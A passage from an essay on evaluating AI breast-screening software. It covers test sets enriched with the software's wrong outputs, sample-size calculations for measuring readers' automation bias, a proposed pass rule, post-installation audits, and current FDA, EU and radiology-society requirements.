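The best source of wrong outputs for these tests is the software's own mistakes on archived cases. Researchers should keep even the missed cancers that no reader is likely to see. The software can't lower accuracy on those, but leaving them out would exaggerate the average loss across all the cancers it misses.

The FDA accepts test sets with extra cancers or extra difficult cases, but it does not recommend choosing cases by how the software performed on them. A set like that would give a false picture of the product's overall effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the set in two parts and never mixing them in the overall result. Here is an example for software that misses 10% of cancers and flags 10% of healthy women:

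| Part of the test set | Cancers | Healthy women | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, drawn at random from each group | 200 | 200 | About 20 missed cancers and 20 false alarms |
| Added cases, chosen because the software was wrong | 60 | 60 | 60 missed cancers and 60 false alarms |

Investigators estimate the overall effect from the main set alone, as the FDA advises. They estimate the loss of accuracy on wrong AI outputs separately for all 80 missed cancers and all 80 false alarms. Readers see one mixed set and don't know which part a case belongs to.

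This design would save each reader about 18 hours. At 30 seconds per mammogram, the pace of the readers in Gommers and colleagues' study, reading 520 cases twice would take just under nine hours. A random sample would need 800 cancers to include 80 missed ones, and reading those twice, along with mammograms from 800 healthy women, would take nearly 27 hours.

The disadvantage is that 160 of the 520 outputs, or 31%, are wrong, far more than the 10% of a random sample. Readers may notice and grow suspicious, which would make the measured loss in accuracy smaller than the loss in routine work. Researchers can check for this by comparing the loss on cases readers saw early with the loss on cases they saw late.

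Some products make too few real mistakes to fill the added part of the test. Guo and colleagues' lung model was wrong on 2.3% of cases, so collecting 80 errors would take about 3,500 cases. Saraf and colleagues' software missed none of 109 cancers. Its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, but the study provides no missed cancers to show readers. In such cases, researchers have to plant errors.

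To plant a false all-clear, researchers take a cancer that the software marked and show it to the reader without the mark. The choice of cancer affects the result a great deal. Removing the mark from an obvious cancer tests whether the reader will ignore something she can plainly see, but the software's real misses tend to be faint. Cancers whose scores only just reached the threshold are better candidates, because the software nearly missed them. For false alarms, researchers can show marks that fell just below the threshold as if they had passed it. They can also use an earlier or weaker version of the same software, much as Lee and colleagues used an AI trained on a tenth of the images.

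Researchers should measure the loss of accuracy separately for real and planted AI errors. They can pool the results if the losses are similar. Otherwise, the real errors are the better guide, even though there are fewer of them.

### How many wrong outputs are enough

The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of cases with wrong outputs. For each cancer the software missed, researchers take the share of readers who recall the woman without the software and subtract the share who recall her with it. If seven of ten readers recall her without the software and four recall her with it, the loss for that case is 0.3. The loss on wrong outputs, h, is the average of these differences over all these cancers.

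These case-level changes vary. Readers may lose nothing on a cancer that is either obvious or invisible, and a great deal on one that is faint but visible. A standard deviation of 0.35 is a reasonable assumption. If half of the missed cancers lost 64 points and the other half lost none, the average loss would be 32 points, as in Nottingham, and the standard deviation would be 0.32 before counting readers' ordinary inconsistency. The 95% interval then extends on each side of the average by:

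1.96 × 0.35 / √(number of wrong outputs)

If the software misses 10% of cancers, a set of 200 cancers contains 20 wrong outputs, and the interval is about 15 points on either side. If the measured loss is 15 points, the true loss could then be anything from zero to 30. With 80 wrong outputs, the interval narrows to about 8 points on either side, but a random sample would need 800 cancers to include that many. At five cancers per 1,000 women, finding 800 takes about 160,000 screening examinations, so most companies would have to use archives from several hospitals. The same assumption gives an interval of about 18 points on either side for the 14 missed cancers in the Nottingham study.

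It is tempting to make up for a shortage of cases by recruiting more readers, who are easier to find than missed cancers. This helps only a little. The variation in case-level changes has two sources, real differences between cases and the inconsistency of individual readers. More readers average out the inconsistency, but the differences between cases remain:

variance of the average loss = (variance between cases + reader inconsistency / number of readers) / number of cases

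In the table, the differences between cases have a standard deviation of 0.30, and reader inconsistency is set so that ten readers give the overall figure of 0.35. Each entry is half the width of the 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Readers | 20 wrong outputs | 40 wrong outputs | 80 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Unlimited | 13 | 9 | 7 |

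If a test includes only 20 cancers that the software missed, the estimate of how much accuracy readers lose would have an uncertainty of 13 points, even with an unlimited number of readers. The test would measure the loss on those 20 cancers precisely, but the software's next 20 misses might be fainter or more obvious. Five readers and 80 missed cancers would give a better estimate.

A test still needs more than a handful of readers, because the table doesn't account for differences in how easily readers are swayed. If their true losses varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for ten readers and 80 wrong outputs would widen from ±8 points to about ±10. Twenty readers would bring it back to about ±8. The FDA recommends intervals that account for variation among both readers and cases, and the same standard should apply to the loss on wrong outputs.

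### A pass rule

A pass rule has to be fixed before the study starts, or a company could choose the limit after seeing the result. The numbers here are proposals for breast screening, and other tasks would need different ones. A product would have to meet three requirements:

1. On the main set, assisted sensitivity must be non-inferior to unaided sensitivity with a margin of 5 points, meaning that the lower end of the 95% interval for the change must be above −5. The product must also be significantly better than unaided reading on whatever benefit the company claims for it.
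2. The upper end of the 95% interval for the loss on wrong outputs must be below 30 points, for missed cancers and for false alarms separately.
3. The net change in sensitivity, recalculated with the software's miss rate doubled, must not be negative.

The first requirement uses a margin of 5 points because 200 cancers are too few to test a much smaller margin reliably. If the case-level changes over the whole main set have a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval extends about 3.5 points on either side, and a product that doesn't change sensitivity would pass about four times in five. With a margin of 3 points, the same product would usually fail by chance.

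The third requirement allows for drift, the gradual or sudden shift in a product's error rate as machines, patients or software versions change. It doubles the measured e in the formula for the net effect, (1 − e) × g − e × h. Doubling is a judgement, so a company that knows how its product's miss rate varies between hospitals and machines could instead use the worst rate it has found.

Here is how three invented products would do if each study included 80 missed cancers:

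| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers the software misses | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain on right outputs | 5 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Loss on missed cancers | 15 points | 32 points | 32 points |
| Upper end of the interval for the loss | 23 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| Net change in sensitivity | +3.0 | +1.3 | +6.0 |
| Net change if the miss rate doubles | +1.0 | −2.4 | +4.0 |
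| Result | Passes | Fails 2 and 3 | Fails 2 |

All three products would be non-inferior to unaided reading on the main set. Product B has the Nottingham loss and the assumed gain of 5 points, and it would pass a test of average sensitivity alone.

The recalculated net change is less certain than it looks, mostly because of uncertainty in the gain. The gain applies to 80% of cancers even after the miss rate doubles, so an error of 3 points in the gain moves the result by 2.4 points, while an error of 8 points in the loss moves it by only 1.6. The third requirement can identify a product like B, but it can't reliably distinguish between products whose net change is close to zero.

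False alarms need to be checked in actual screening too, because a reader study measures them too imprecisely. On 200 healthy women, the interval for the change in specificity would also be about 3.5 points on either side, or 35 recalls per 1,000 women, which is more than twice as many needless recalls as either group had in MASAI. In actual screening, if radiologists recall 3% of 10,000 women, the interval is only about 0.3 points on either side, so a hospital could learn within months whether false alarms were raising its recall rate. It can't learn about missed cancers that quickly, so the laboratory test should use most of its cases to measure those.

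### Objections to testing with wrong outputs

Planted errors may be unnatural. Researchers may remove a mark but leave the overall score unchanged, or alter the category but leave a heatmap that contradicts it, as may have happened in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment. Readers could then detect the error from a mismatch that would never occur in practice. This is a good reason to use real errors first and, when planting errors, to alter every part of the display consistently. The test still needs wrong outputs, because without them the hospital can't measure how much accuracy readers lose when the AI is wrong.

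Another objection is that deception works only once. Bernstein and colleagues had to exclude a radiologist who partly guessed the purpose of their study, and radiologists who have taken part in one test will expect wrong outputs in the next. Tests that use the product's real errors require no deception, because readers see what the product actually produced. If the errors are planted, researchers can tell readers in advance that some outputs may differ from what the product would show, without saying which. Readers who know this will probably be warier than they are at work, so the test will understate the loss of accuracy. A product that fails anyway would probably do worse in use, but a narrow pass is less reassuring.

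Each test should also have new readers. The FDA gives the same advice to companies that reuse test cases, for the related reason that both readers and software can adapt to a familiar set. It recommends drawing the cases at random from a larger, growing collection, limiting how often any case appears, logging every access, and showing developers only summary results. A national screening programme could hold such a collection and test every company's product on it, which would spread the cost of gathering hundreds of cases of missed cancer.

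The hardest objection to answer is that useful products may fail the test. Product C raises sensitivity by 6 percentage points and would still raise it by 4 if its miss rate doubled. Its miss rate would have to reach 20%, four times the measured rate, to cancel the gain. If five in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, rejecting Product C would mean missing about 30 more cancers per 100,000 women screened.

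The limit on the loss protects against failures much larger than a doubling. Suppose the software misses half of the cancers on images from a new mammography machine. Sensitivity on that machine would be 12 points below unaided reading with product C, and 1 point below with a product that had the same gain but a loss of only 10 points. Hospitals might not discover such a failure for a long time, so limiting the loss matters even when the average benefit is large.

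Still, rejecting product C outright would be hard to defend. A sensible rule would let the company change the threshold or the display and test again with new readers. If the loss stays high, a hospital could accept the product on condition that it checks the miss rate on each of its machines and switches the software off if the rate exceeds a stated limit. Product B should not get conditional acceptance, because a modest rise in its miss rate would make readers less accurate than they are alone, and an ordinary hospital couldn't measure the rise in time.

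### Checks after installation

Brady and colleagues describe an update to a breast screening product that changed the recall rate so much that users had to reset the threshold. They recommend that hospitals test software on their own images before using it, repeat the test after any relevant change to the software or equipment, and review its performance at least once a year. They also suggest keeping a fixed set of known cases, including difficult ones, and running the software on it regularly. In a survey they cite, a large majority of users didn't regularly assess the accuracy of their AI.

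In her editorial on the Nottingham study, Clauser makes a similar recommendation because of automation bias. Hall quotes her as writing that the most reliable solution is probably for each institution to evaluate its AI regularly on a separate set of images representative of its own patients.

These audits measure how often the software is wrong but not how readers respond. A hospital can account for both by putting its own miss rate into the formula with the gain and loss from the acceptance test. The net change becomes negative above a miss rate of 25% for product A and 13.5% for product B.

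A single hospital will struggle to measure the miss rate precisely. In a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year, about 100 will have cancer. If the software misses ten of those cancers, the true miss rate could be between about 5% and 18%. That is precise enough to accept product A but not product B. Hospitals that use the same software on the same type of machine could pool their cases. Brady and colleagues suggest shared registries for this purpose and say that pilot projects have begun.

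The choice of cancers for the audit can also hide the problem. Suppose the software leaves 10 of 100 cancers unmarked, and radiologists using it find 85% of the marked cancers and 39% of the unmarked ones. They find about 80 cancers, four of them unmarked. An audit of only the cancers found at screening would put the software's miss rate at 5%, half the true figure, because it leaves out the cancers that the software led readers to overlook. The audit has to include interval cancers, which take a year or two to appear, or use cancers that radiologists found without the software.

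Comparing the AI's output with the radiologist's final report has a more severe form of the same weakness. Brady and colleagues suggest this comparison as a stand-in for accuracy when the true diagnosis isn't available. If a radiologist follows a false all-clear, her report agrees with the software, and the case counts as a success. Automation bias would make the product look better each year. Brady and colleagues write that users typically notice the software's failures before they finish their reports. This is probably true of false alarms on brain scans, but the Nottingham readers overlooked most of the cancers the software missed.

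A hospital can avoid much of this by running the software silently before launch. The software analyses every image, but nobody sees the output, so the radiologists still make their decisions unaided. After a few months the hospital has a local false alarm rate. As diagnoses come in, it also gets a miss rate, a collection of real wrong outputs from its own machines, and a record of how often its radiologists found the cancers that the software missed. Wrong AI output can lower their detection of those cancers by at most that rate.

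Hospitals could also test readers after the launch by planting cases in routine work, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real baggage. An archived mammogram with a cancer that the software missed would appear in the queue as an ordinary case, and the system would reveal the planted cancer as soon as the radiologist had decided. If the software misses 10% of cancers, a British reader encounters only two or three unmarked cancers a year in ordinary work. One planted case every two weeks would add 26 a year.

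To measure the loss, the system would have to hide the software's output from a random half of the readers on each planted case. With only a year's 26 cases, the interval would still extend more than 11 points on either side, however many readers saw them, so a hospital would need several years or several partners. The system must also keep planted images out of real patients' records, and the extra cases take time and may make readers slightly quicker to recall patients. But readers would get regular evidence of what the software tends to miss, which general warnings don't provide.

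### What regulators and radiology societies ask for

None of the main official documents on assisted reading currently requires a separate result on wrong outputs.

The FDA's final guidance on reader studies comes closest to the test described here. American regulations already require companies that sell software of this class to show that it improves readers' performance. The guidance, which isn't binding, recommends reporting results by subgroups defined by, for example, the type, size and location of the lesion. Its examples don't include whether the software was right, which probably changes the software's effect on readers more than any other factor. A company that follows the guidance already has the data to compare cases where the software was right with cases where it was wrong, but it may have too few wrong outputs for a precise answer.

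The guidance excludes software that diagnoses, software that combines detection with diagnosis, and triage software. The agency advises companies that make these products to contact it. A product that suggests a BI-RADS category, as in the experiments with wrong categories, would probably be excluded.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers AI in medical devices more broadly, but it is still a draft marked "Not for implementation". The FDA earlier listed finishing it as a second-tier priority. The agency has now made it one of its top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In the draft's section on describing the device, the FDA asks companies to explain who will use the software, how its outputs fit into clinical work, and how adjustable features such as heatmaps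 and alert thresholds might affect users' decisions. A company could meet those particular requests with a written description, without measuring how readers perform.

FDA (2026) also announced a discussion paper in August on medical devices whose AI generates text or other open-ended output. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency proposes to judge a device's risk partly by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. It lists silent running, which it calls shadow deployment, as a possible kind of evidence. The paper does not commit the FDA to anything, but its approach to risk would give regulators a reason to ask how often users rely on incorrect outputs.

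Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions by name automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Companies must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of this tendency and to disregard or override the output. The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether they do. Awareness may not help much, since a video about the pitfalls of medical AI made no significant difference to radiologists' errors in a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues.

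The duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

The five radiology societies behind the 2024 statement also treat automation bias as a known risk. Brady and colleagues define it to include failing to notice when an AI tool has failed, such as when it leaves a cancer unmarked. For each expected software error, they advise purchasers to ask how likely people are to notice it, how likely they are to correct it, and what happens to the patient if they don't. Answering the first two questions would come close to measuring how much accuracy readers lose when the AI is wrong. But the societies present them as points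 to consider before buying, and their advice on testing and monitoring deals mostly with the software's own accuracy. They recommend measuring the combined accuracy of radiologist and AI, but don't ask for separate figures for right and wrong outputs.
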